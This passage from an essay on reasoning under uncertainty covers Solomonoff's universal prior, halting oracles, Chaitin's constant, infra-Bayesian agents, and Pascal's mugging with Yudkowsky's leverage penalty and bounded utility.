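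In 1996 Paolo Ghirardato proposed a way to do without the probabilities. An act could have a set of possible consequences in each listed state, and a person could value the set by a weighted average of its best and worst members. In the earlier example of the umbrella and the investment in Haiti, the investment yields either 10 or −100 whatever the weather. If w is the weight on the worst result, the investment's value is 10 − 110w, which is higher than the umbrella's 5 or 6 only if w is below about 4 percent. The person no longer needs a probability for a revolution, but she must still know that she could lose 100. Dominitz and Manski's own proposal, to put bounds on welfare in the residual state, likewise requires somebody to say how good or bad the unknown could be.

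## Universal priors and the device no computable theory contains, 1964 to 2023

Shimony's catch-all and Ghirardato's sets of consequences both compensate for incomplete lists. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that might not need such a correction, because it contains every hypothesis that one can write as a computer program.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff treated experience as a string of zeros and ones, and learning as the task of predicting the next digit. Any program that prints digits is then a hypothesis about everything a person will ever observe. Imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each of its digits. The chance of producing a particular program p, with a length of ℓ(p) digits, is 2^−ℓ(p). The probability of observing a string x is the chance of producing some program whose output begins with x. *Large Language Models as Computable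 Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. This is the universal prior. No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Programs that have printed a wrong digit drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights.

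Babbage's engine left open what starting odds to give "it adds one for ever" against "it adds one up to 100,000,001 and then changes". The universal prior settles this by favouring the first rule, because its program is shorter. If describing the change takes 40 extra binary digits, the odds against it are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, to one. These figures depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. The prior runs into trouble with claims of enormous impact, because length has little to do with stakes. A promise of a trillion dollars takes hardly more digits to write than a promise of a million.

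### The loss theorem

We can compare forecasters by giving each a loss of log₂(1/q) bits for every digit, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the digit that appeared. The loss is one bit when q is 50 percent, two bits when it is 25 percent, and zero when it is 100 percent. Over a whole string x, the losses add up to log₂(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the string.

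One can also write the universal prior as a weighted average that includes every computable forecaster, meaning every forecaster whose probabilities a program could calculate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that such an average does nearly as well as any of its members. If a forecaster μ has weight w, then M(x) is at least w · μ(x), because that is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms gives

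log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(x)) + log₂(1/w).

If the shortest program for μ has k digits, w is about 2^−k, so the universal prior loses at most about k bits more than μ does. This bound holds for every string, whatever its length or source. Suppose a 1,000-digit program repeatedly assigns 90 percent probability to the outcome that occurs, while the universal prior assigns it 50 percent. The program gains about 0.85 bits on the universal prior each time, so this can happen no more than about 1,200 times unless the universal prior does better than the program on other outcomes.

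Sterkenburg distinguishes two reasons for using the universal prior. The first is that nature may be computable. If a computable process generates the observations, whether or not it involves chance, the forecasts almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) credits this result to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. The second reason is that forecasters are computable. Sterkenburg cites a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that the limits on what statisticians can compute need not apply to nature. The loss theorem needs no assumption about nature. Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) says that the universal prior performs well even in environments that are not computable. This must mean well relative to computable forecasters, because the theorem guarantees little on a sequence that all of them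 predict badly.

Nobody can calculate the universal prior. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable forecaster can learn every computable pattern. For any such forecaster, there is a program that works out its next forecast and prints a binary digit to which the forecaster assigns a probability of at most one half. The forecaster loses at least one bit on every digit, while the program that prints the sequence could predict it perfectly. We can only approximate M(x) from below, by running all programs side by side and adding the weight of each one that prints x. Some programs will run for ever without printing x, and there is no general way to tell which.

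### The halting problem and Dai's aliens

A program halts if it eventually stops. For example, a program might search the even numbers above 2 and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Running a program can show that it halts but never that it runs forever.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if H's answer is that it does not, so H is wrong about D.

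An oracle for the halting problem is an imaginary device that always correctly says whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing's proof shows only that such a device cannot be a computer running a program. Nobody knows how to build one, just as nobody knows how to build a box that makes energy from nothing.

In *is induction unformalizable?*, an e-mail to a discussion list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagined aliens contacting Earth and announcing that some of the laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, and provide a free sample that nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, and many people want to buy one. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior. It declares that such boxes have zero probability, that the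 sample must have answered every question correctly by chance, and that nobody may buy one.

Dai concluded that the universal prior does not fully capture what people mean by learning from experience, because some evidence could persuade people that uncomputable things exist. Like Anna, who was certain that the energy box was a fake, the AI assigns the device zero probability. Anna had considered the box before rejecting it, but the AI's zero comes from a rule that was meant to include every possibility.

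### Stronger machines

Dai saw that letting programs consult a halting oracle, and weighting them by length as before, would not fix the prior. Programs that can consult the oracle have a harder halting problem of their own, and Turing's proof still works because D can consult the oracle too. A device that solved this harder problem would again have a probability of zero. Letting programs consult that device as well would create a still harder problem, and so on without end.

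Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same regress for forecasters. Whatever fixed, deterministic oracle the machines consult, they cannot compute the best forecaster for their own class. A reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use that same oracle, avoids this by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction. The best forecaster for these machines is then one of the machines. This doesn't answer Dai's complaint, though, because one can still number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Cantor's proof implies that there are more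 infinite sequences of digits than such a list can cover.

Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by using the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define almost everything they study. In the resulting prior, a description of l symbols adds n^−l to the weight of the object it describes, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet. A halting oracle has a short description, roughly "the set of all programs that halt", so the prior gives it a positive probability.

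By the time of the e-mail, Dai had found a device that this prior also excludes, one that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula in the language of set theory can define truth for that whole language. With such a formula, one could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. The device therefore has no finite description in set theory, and its weight is zero. Dai considered such a device very unlikely but not impossible, and wondered whether no formalism can fully capture induction, whether the right one is still to be found, or whether the intuition is mistaken.

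### What the AI should have expected

The AI in the story misapplies its own prior. It is right to assign zero probability to the claim that the box will answer every possible question correctly, but it is wrong to attribute the box's answers so far to luck.

Suppose the scientists number all programs and ask whether each of the first million halts, which would take 114 years at one question an hour. Anyone who knew how many of these programs halt could work out every answer by running them all side by side until that many had stopped. The rest would never halt. The count takes only 20 binary digits, so a program of perhaps a few hundred digits could print all million correct answers. The universal prior's total loss on those answers is at most about the length of that program, so it could give a probability of 50 percent or less to only a few hundred of them. By the end, the AI should be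 almost sure that the next answer will be right, while still giving zero probability to the answers being right for ever. The rule of succession leads to the same combination for the sunrise.

No finite test could distinguish an oracle from a large enough table of answers. The scientists can confirm "this program never halts" only if they have a proof, and any procedure they use to check the box is a finite computation, so a larger one could work out which replies would satisfy them.

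In *RE*, a reply sent twenty minutes after Dai's e-mail, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005) argued that "uncomputable" means the same to a finite mind as "uncomputable with the resources I have", and that any sound account of induction must therefore give the two the same probability. The premise seems right, but the conclusion does not follow. If no evidence can separate two hypotheses, their relative odds never change, as with the two rules for Babbage's engine, but those odds need not have been even to begin with. Taken literally, equal probabilities would also leave zero probability for devices that are computable but too complex for us to reproduce, such as the table of answers.

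A buyer may not care whether she gets an oracle or a table, because a table is worth as much to her as an oracle if it contains the answer to every question she will ever ask. So the AI's own forecasts imply that people should have been allowed to buy the boxes at a reasonable price.

### The printed digits of Chaitin's constant

In a harder case for the universal prior, the aliens provide a sheet of paper instead of the box. They claim the digits printed on it are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's constant (Ω), the probability that a program written by tossing coins will halt.

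The first n digits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n digits. The method is to run all programs side by side, add a program's weight of 2^−ℓ to a running total when it halts, and stop when the total reaches the number given by those n digits. Any program of n digits or fewer that is still running will never halt, because its weight would push the total above Ω. Unlike the million answers, which could be compressed into a count of 20 digits, the digits of Ω can't be compressed any further, so a program that prints the first n of them must be about n digits long. The universal prior can therefore beat random guessing on these digits by at most a fixed number of bits.

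People check the first few digits on the sheet quickly, and over the following generations they check a few more. Suppose someone initially gives the sheet a one in a million chance of being genuine, and expects each printed digit to be right half the time if it isn't. After 20 correct digits her odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1, so she is almost sure of the next one. The objection to the universal prior is that it still gives the next digit a 50 percent chance of being right, since no program can predict Ω.

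For forecasts, the loss theorem answers this objection. The forecaster has already observed the printed digits, so predicting the checked digits only requires copying them. A program that contains the thousand digits once and prints them twice is much shorter than one that contains two unrelated strings of a thousand digits.

The rule "treat the printed digits as coin tosses, then copy them" loses 1,000 bits on the sheet and none on the checks. Suppose this rule takes 100 digits to write as a program. The universal prior then loses at most about 1,100 bits in all. It loses at least 1,000 bits minus a fixed amount on the sheet, so it can lose only about 100 bits plus that fixed amount on the checks. If it kept giving each digit on the checks 50 percent, it would lose 100 bits after 100 digits.

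The mathematics is more complicated if the aliens reveal one digit at a time and people check each before seeing the next. The observations then come in pairs, such as 00 11 00 00 11. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that the universal prior can fail to learn even very simple patterns that cover only some of the digits. Some programs print everything seen so far and then stop, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next digit add up to less than one. A forecaster who rescales them to add up to one will eventually learn any computable pattern of this kind, even if the other digits have no structure.

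But learning can be slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) proved in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that for repeated digits the errors can shrink so gradually that their sum is infinite. This is consistent with the loss theorem, which limits the total over all digits, because a forecaster's losses on the second digit of each pair can offset her gains on the first.

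A more practical difficulty is that people may run out of digits they can check. Chaitin proved that any given set of axioms can settle only finitely many digits of Ω, and people would probably manage far fewer. If they stop at 50, the universal prior might still be assigning each digit a probability of about 50 percent, while the person who came to trust the sheet after 30 has forecast the last 20 almost perfectly. The theorem limits how large her lead can become, but it doesn't guarantee enough checks for the prior to close it.

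The theorem does not cover beliefs about things nobody will observe. If the sheet is genuine, a person who trusts it is right about digit 900, which no one will ever check. The universal prior assigns probabilities only to observations. One of its programs might simulate a person who trusts the sheet, and that program would gain weight as her forecasts came true, but its weight would be the same whether or not she was right about digit 900.

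A further problem for decisions is that the theorem measures losses in bits rather than dollars. Suppose a ticket costs $600,000 and pays $1,000,000 if the next digit on the sheet is correct. The person puts the chance at 99 percent, so she values the ticket at $990,000 and buys it. The AI puts the chance at 50 percent, so it values the ticket at $500,000 and doesn't buy it. If the digit is correct, the AI's loss exceeds hers by less than one bit, but it has missed a $400,000 profit. The theorem limits how often this can happen but not how much money is at stake each time. It also assumes that the forecaster keeps receiving observations, and an AI that bans the boxes may never see the evidence that would change its forecasts.

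### Sets of probabilities

The copying rule determines the checked digits, whatever the printed digits are. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis cannot leave the printed digits unspecified, because it has to give every digit a probability. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence in which every second digit is zero and the others might come from a halting oracle. Kosoy said that Bayesians have a "dogmatic belief" in a simple world, since they are certain that one of their hypotheses describes all of it.

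Kosoy and Alexander Appel had proposed an alternative in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel wrote under the name Diffractor. They wanted a theory for AI systems that learn by acting in a world too complex for them to model, partly because the world contains the systems themselves. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis that every second digit is zero is the set of all distributions that give those zeros a probability of one, whatever they imply about the other digits. The agent puts ordinary weights on such sets. Within each set, it values an action by its lowest expected utility under any of the distributions.

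Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the aliens' box is right whenever people can check it, and 0.1 to a hypothesis that leaves everything open. A contract costs $100 and pays $1,000 if the next hundred checkable answers are correct. In the worst case, she gains $900 under the first hypothesis and loses $100 under the second, so the contract's value is 0.9 × 900 − 0.1 × 100, or $800. She should sign it, even though neither hypothesis contains a model of how an oracle works. But she would pay nothing for answers that nobody can check, because those could all be wrong under either hypothesis.

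Updating takes more care than under Bayes's rule. In one of Kosoy and Appel's examples, an agent sees a fair coin land and then calls heads or tails without knowing which of two payment schemes applies.

| Coin and call | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, calls heads | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, calls tails | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, calls heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails, calls tails | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, a plan to call tails every time guarantees an average of 0.5, while a plan to call whatever the coin shows guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, either call could earn nothing, so the agent seems to have no reason to keep to the better plan. Kosoy and Appel have the agent store the expected earnings from the branch that did not happen and include them when working out the worst case, so that it calls tails as planned.

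### The price of caution

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment it chose repeatedly between two levers, the first paying out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could reset both probabilities before every pull. The agent always chose the second lever, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first lever kept paying more, because the mechanism could lower the first lever's probability once the agent switched. As a result, it could earn up to 0.3 less per pull on average than the first lever would have paid. A Bayesian who considered every permitted pair of probabilities equally likely would also choose the second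 lever, so in this case the worst-case rule beats only Bayesians whose priors favour the first lever.

A second experiment measured more directly how much caution reduces an agent's earnings. One lever paid out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agents had to find out which was which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying lever also occasionally cost the agent 1,000. Unlike the infra-Bayesian agent, the Bayesian agent assigned a probability to the risky world. Regret is the difference between the expected earnings from the best possible choice and the agent's own expected earnings.

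| Share of worlds that were risky | Bayesian's probability for a risky world | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better when the Bayesian had badly underestimated the danger, and no better when the Bayesian had the right probability. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 equals the regret from 99 pulls of the worse lever. It almost always avoided the better lever because of a trap that was rarely there. Both agents were also given the possibility of a trap from the start. If the infra-Bayesian agent's sets had not included that possibility, its worst-case calculation would not have protected it.

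## Tiny prior probabilities and overwhelming evidence: Pascal's mugging (2007) and Pascal's Muggle (2013)

The universal prior gives a lower probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions, but doesn't lower it further for high stakes. The stranger with the energy box could therefore have persuaded even a very sceptical buyer to buy just by naming a larger sum, which would have taken only a few more words.

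### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posed a puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars. The stranger threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow stands for a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), or 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation. A very short program could print any of these numbers if it had enough time and memory, so containing one barely lowers a hypothesis's probability under the universal prior.

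The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. The mugging doesn't require an infinite reward. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Bostrom's mugger offered a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers this too few to cause trouble, because he would readily put the chance that a passer-by has such powers below one in a quintillion. Even a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives can be discounted in the same way. A full description of the mugger, his motives and the physics of his universe would probably take more than 332 binary digits, which would put its prior probability below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if he promises to save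 a googolplex of lives, a 1 followed by a googol zeros, the description would have to be more than three googol digits long to have the same effect, and nobody can seriously claim that it is.

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky answered the objection that paying the mugger might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. He said the two probabilities would have to match exactly. If they differed by one part in 2^googolplex, multiplying the difference by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still leave a number about as large as 3↑↑↑↑3. They probably do differ, because people who make threats carry them out slightly more often than they do the reverse.

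### De Blanc's theorem

The problem can arise even if nobody makes a threat. When the universal prior is used to predict the next digit, each program contributes at most its weight, so the total is finite. But expected utility multiplies each weight by a utility, and utilities may grow faster than the weights shrink, so that total may not be finite.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the puzzle with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that under broad conditions they do. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) models the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has three conditions.

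- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities do not shrink too fast. If we number all the programs, some computable rule must give a positive lower limit for the probability of each function on the list.
- The utility of the answers, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit.

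The expected utility of the new input then does not converge.

The proof uses B(n), the largest answer that any of the first n programs gives to the new input. No computable function stays above B(n) for all large n. If one did, we could add a constant to it to get a computable function F that is always above B. We could then write a program that computes its own number p on the list, computes F(p) and prints it. B(p) would then be at least F(p), which contradicts the choice of F.

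For each program that answers the new input, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with every past result and then produces an outcome with utility at least as large as the program's answer. The utilities of these hypotheses can grow as fast as B, while their probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. Infinitely many of them therefore have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

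A computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. If it is unbounded, more evidence does not help, because the hypotheses that prevent convergence agree with all of the evidence.

De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. It assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc admits is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. The result can be avoided by dropping that assumption, excluding some computable environments, or using a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution.

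### The leverage penalty

Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* attributes another response to a comment that the economist Robin Hanson left under the original post. Hanson suggested doubting that any one person could affect the fate of a huge number of victims. Yudkowsky says he saw the point only when another commenter, Michael Vassar, repeated it. He then restated it by arguing that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's lives. Only about one person in N can have sole control over the fate of N people, so anyone's prior probability of being that person should be about 1/N. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty.

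With the penalty, an offer to save N lives is worth N × 1/N, or one life, whatever N is. That is still too much, because paying five dollars to save one life would be worthwhile. The total value of all possible offers also fails to converge, because offers to save N lives, N + 1 lives and so on each add one life. Yudkowsky therefore also kept the penalty for length. An offer that takes k digits to describe is then worth about 2^−k lives, and all the offers together are worth no more than one life.

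Readers soon found gaps in the penalty. A mugger could threaten N pigs, and the person he threatens knows she is not a pig, so she can't reason that she might have been any of the victims. Yudkowsky's later version addresses this by counting positions in a network of causes and effects, regardless of who or what occupies them. The penalty also does not follow from the universal prior, which assigns weights to programs rather than to the people inside them, so anyone who wants to use both has to add the penalty separately.

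### A hole in the sky

In the 2013 dialogue, a mugger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex lives. His victim refuses because she puts her chance of affecting so many people at about one in a googolplex. A gap edged with blue fire then opens in the sky and people scream in the next street, but she still refuses. She can believe that he runs the world as a computer simulation, but not that he will save a googolplex people if she pays. She says that believing this would take something like a googol bits of evidence, and that the chance of her neurons having rearranged themselves to produce the same experience will always be higher than one in a googolplex. The essay's title comes from the Harry Potter books, where a Muggle is a person without magic.

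A few days later, at the physics institute where she works, a colleague bursts in with simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. The victim realizes that our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so everyone now alive would be in a position to affect a googolplex lives, and she concludes from this that the equations must be wrong.

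The second scene is more damaging than the first, because most people would forgive someone for distrusting a man in an alley, but these equations involve no magic and pass every ordinary scientific test. The only reason to doubt them is the number of people they would allow to exist.

### 226 bits and a googol bits

A less extreme version of the same prior does no harm. Yudkowsky supposed that the galaxies within our reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ people have ever lived on Earth. If others could decide the same fates on up to ten occasions, the prior probability of being among those 10¹¹ people is about 10 × 10¹¹/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸.

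One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds. The table gives the number of bits needed to bring each hypothesis to even odds.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty coin tosses gave one particular sequence | about 1 in a million | 20 |
| The energy box is real | 1 in a billion | 30 |
| We are early humans who can affect 10⁸⁰ centuries of life | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 |
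| One person can save a googolplex lives | 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

A person can collect 226 bits by looking around a room. If only early humans have experiences like hers, those experiences are about 10⁶⁹ times as probable for an early human as for a randomly chosen inhabitant of the universe. Yudkowsky concludes that, in general, a person's experiences must be at least as rare as her leverage. He therefore objects to dismissing every attempt to prevent human extinction as a Pascal's mugging. The theory still works with stakes of 10⁸⁰, and the probabilities involved need not be tiny.

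He also warns that someone can become a Muggle without assigning any extreme probabilities. She can start with a prior of one in a million and then dismiss each new piece of evidence because deluded people think they have such evidence too. She will never change her mind either.

For a googolplex, the senses limit how strong the evidence can be. Yudkowsky assumed they deliver a million binary digits a second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each. That is about 3 × 10¹⁵ digits with a likelihood ratio of at most about 10¹² each, or roughly 10^(4 × 10¹⁶) in total. Even the much more generous limit he used, 10^(10²⁶), is far smaller than a googolplex, which is 10^(10¹⁰⁰).

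These limits depend on how probable she thought the experience was beforehand. Probability theory allows a single flash of light to have a likelihood ratio of a googolplex, because the amount of sensory data does not by itself limit the strength of the evidence. For the flash to be that strong, she would have to be sure, at googolplex-to-one odds, that she would never see it unless the mugger was honest. That means giving equally tiny odds to every fraud, dream and stroke that could produce a flash, which is the same difficulty as with Hammond's infinitesimal probabilities.

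### What the bystanders may believe

Everyone in the street can see the hole and hear the offer, but the mugger has asked only one of them for money. If the penalty applies only to her, the same evidence could convince the others but not her. One reply is that the penalty should apply to places as well as people. In a universe of a googolplex people, hardly anyone is near a person facing such a decision, so the bystanders should be about as doubtful as she is.

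This resolves the street case but not the case of the equations. One of the googolplex descendants who examined the same equations and telescope data would have no reason to doubt them, because she would occupy no special position. So under the leverage penalty, whether a law of physics is credible depends on when one lives, even if the evidence for it stays the same.

### Paying while disbelieving

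Yudkowsky noticed that a person who keeps the leverage penalty can still act on the hole in the sky. Suppose the mugger offers to save N lives, and the hole is a billion times more probable if he is honest. Her probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N. Multiplied by N lives, that gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars, so she pays. Because N cancels, her decision depends only on the strength of his evidence, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

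She now acts sensibly by handing over the money, but she still holds the unreasonable belief that it is almost infinitely unlikely to do any good. Yudkowsky found this "a bit suspicious", and one critic devised a test that shows why. Suppose the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth, the sealed box in the shop really makes energy. Most people who had just watched him open the sky would think the box worth a $100 gamble. But she still puts the probability that he is honest at only 10⁹/N, so her probability for the box stays at one in a billion, and she ignores everything he says except his offer to save lives.

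She would have the same trouble with the dark-energy equations. She could work to protect the descendants the equations allow, but if she had to bet on the next telescope reading, she would bet against the equations.

### Taking the shock as a sign of a mistake

Yudkowsky said he would react differently. He would refuse at first, but when the sky opened he would pay, ask whether another twenty dollars could buy some extra requests, and listen carefully to an explanation of why his prior had been wrong.

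Yudkowsky thinks nobody should give a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to something definite enough to write down in advance, and then see evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰. A person with good priors would meet misleading evidence that strong about once in ten billion days. If such evidence appears anyway, Bayes's rule gives a new probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky recommends asking whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a miscalculation, instead of accepting that result.

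This departs from Bayes's rule, because the rule also works backwards. If H is "the mugger is honest" and E is the hole in the sky, then

P(H) ≥ P(H | E) · P(E).

Suppose a person would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest after seeing the hole, and that she now gives the hole a one in a trillion chance of appearing. Her present probability that he is honest must be at least the product of the two, 10⁻¹⁵. Jaynes used the same method to find his prior for telepathy. In the dialogue, the mugger uses it to demand his five dollars at once, since 10⁻¹⁵ of 3↑↑↑3 lives is still an unimaginable number of lives.

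Yudkowsky's character refuses and admits to being incoherent. His excuse is that he can't work out everything his beliefs imply. He compares himself to someone who accepts a set of axioms and gives a theorem X a probability of 50 percent. When a friend points out a lemma Y, which plainly follows from the axioms and plainly implies X, that person gives "X and Y" 90 percent, more than he gave X alone a minute earlier. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would never do this, because it would already have known about Y. Yudkowsky therefore allows the excuse only for reasoners with limited computing power. He adds that the mugger must actually produce the evidence, not just ask the character to imagine it.

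That last condition is the weak point. Hearing the lemma changed the probability of X without any new observation. If a person can tell by imagining the hole that she would then take the mugger seriously, she has already done the reasoning, and limited computing power no longer explains why she should wait until she sees it. Yudkowsky also argues that she has to give most strange stories minute probabilities so that they do not add up to more than 1. But nobody could think of even 10^(10²⁶) separate stories in a lifetime, so this constraint cannot force the probability of any of them down to one in a googolplex.

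Even so, Yudkowsky's reaction is much closer to what a sensible person would do than the Muggle's, and it resembles Lindley's advice to hold a simple model firmly and abandon it when the data look strange. But it lacks a rule, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "formally a tad underspecified". He did not say how large a shock should trigger the revision, what the new prior should be, or how much to doubt the prior rather than the evidence. He had hoped to find a prior one could program into an AI, but he ended by calling the problem wide open.

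If the agent keeps a small probability, say 10⁻¹⁵, that the argument for the leverage penalty is mistaken, Bayes's rule could handle the hole in the sky by shifting weight onto that possibility. But 10⁻¹⁵ is enormous compared with 1/N. With unbounded utilities, that possibility would dominate the calculation from the start, and the agent would pay the mugger five dollars before seeing any magic.

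### Bounded utility

The repair works if utility has a limit. Suppose nothing the mugger could do would be worth more to a person than a trillion times what five dollars is worth to her. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, his offer is worth at most half a cent, so she refuses. If the hole in the sky raises the probability to 1 in 1,000, the offer may be worth as much as $5 billion, so she pays. She follows Bayes's rule throughout and doesn't need to count the people in a theory before deciding whether to believe it, so she can accept the dark-energy equations as soon as the data support them.

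Bounded utility also has support in decision theory, because Savage's seven postulates imply it. If utility were unbounded, two gambles could both have infinite expected utility even though one had a better outcome in every state. The postulates would then require a person both to prefer the better gamble and to be indifferent between the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows unbounded utilities, but it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

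*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out a drawback of bounded utility: a person who accepts it can no longer hold that one more happy life is equally valuable however many others there are. Many people find that hard to accept, but they don't consistently value each additional life equally either. Given a choice between a certain future with 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and a 10 percent chance of 10¹⁰² with extinction otherwise, hardly anyone would gamble, although the gamble has ten times as many people in expectation.

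Bounding utility can also lead to ugly choices. Suppose a coin toss will give someone a day of happiness if it lands heads, and everyone a trillion days of torture if it lands tails. If a trillion days of torture is already close to the lower limit of her utility, she might let the torture on tails last forever in exchange for a second happy day on heads.

Alex Mennen argues in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* that the leverage penalty does not remove the need for a bound. Let N be the number of lives the mugger mentions, and suppose that all copies of the person being mugged act alike. In a world with N copies and no honest muggers, a policy of paying only wastes money. But in a world with N² copies, honest muggers might approach N of them, each with power over N others, and paying would then save lives. A world with N² copies and only impostors counts against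 paying again, and a world with N³ copies and some honest muggers counts in favor. As more worlds are included, the total value of paying fails to converge, like the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ….

Yudkowsky had suggested a picture that would avoid this, in which each universe has a fixed amount of reality, depending on the length of its program, and divides it among everything it contains. Mennen agrees that expected utilities would then converge, but only because total utility would be bounded. If that is right, the leverage penalty works only when it amounts to bounded utility.

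Other decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and change the decision rule. According to *Evaluating the Infinite*, some have found systematic ways to rank gambles like the St Petersburg game without giving them numerical values. The paper allows infinite values, so a probability p of a heaven worth kω, where ω is infinite, has a value of pkω. This violates the Archimedean axiom unless the probabilities in that axiom can also be infinitesimal.

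Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes to require only that people avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney shows that even this weak rule requires people to take many ordinary gambles with higher expected value, if they are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains.

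The rule doesn't force her to take the mugger's gamble. If his offer succeeds with probability p, it raises her chance of reaching any given level by at most p, however many lives he promises. A small good deed might raise her chance of reaching a particular level by more than p. If so, the mugger's offer does not dominate the deed, and she may decline.

### Guns, bananas and a policy of paying

In a 2017 reply to the dialogue, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would refuse at first and pay after the sky opened, but not because of a leverage penalty. Muggers carry guns because people pay muggers who carry guns, and paying for an unsupported story about a googolplex lives would likewise invite more such stories. This reason disappears once the mugger has torn open the sky, because the feat must have cost him more than five dollars and he could plainly get money more easily in other ways.

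Mowshowitz would replace the leverage penalty with two habits. The first is never to reward people for saying larger numbers, so 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 get the same response when somebody's word is the only evidence for either. The second is to apply Bayes's rule properly to claims of great influence, most of which are false.

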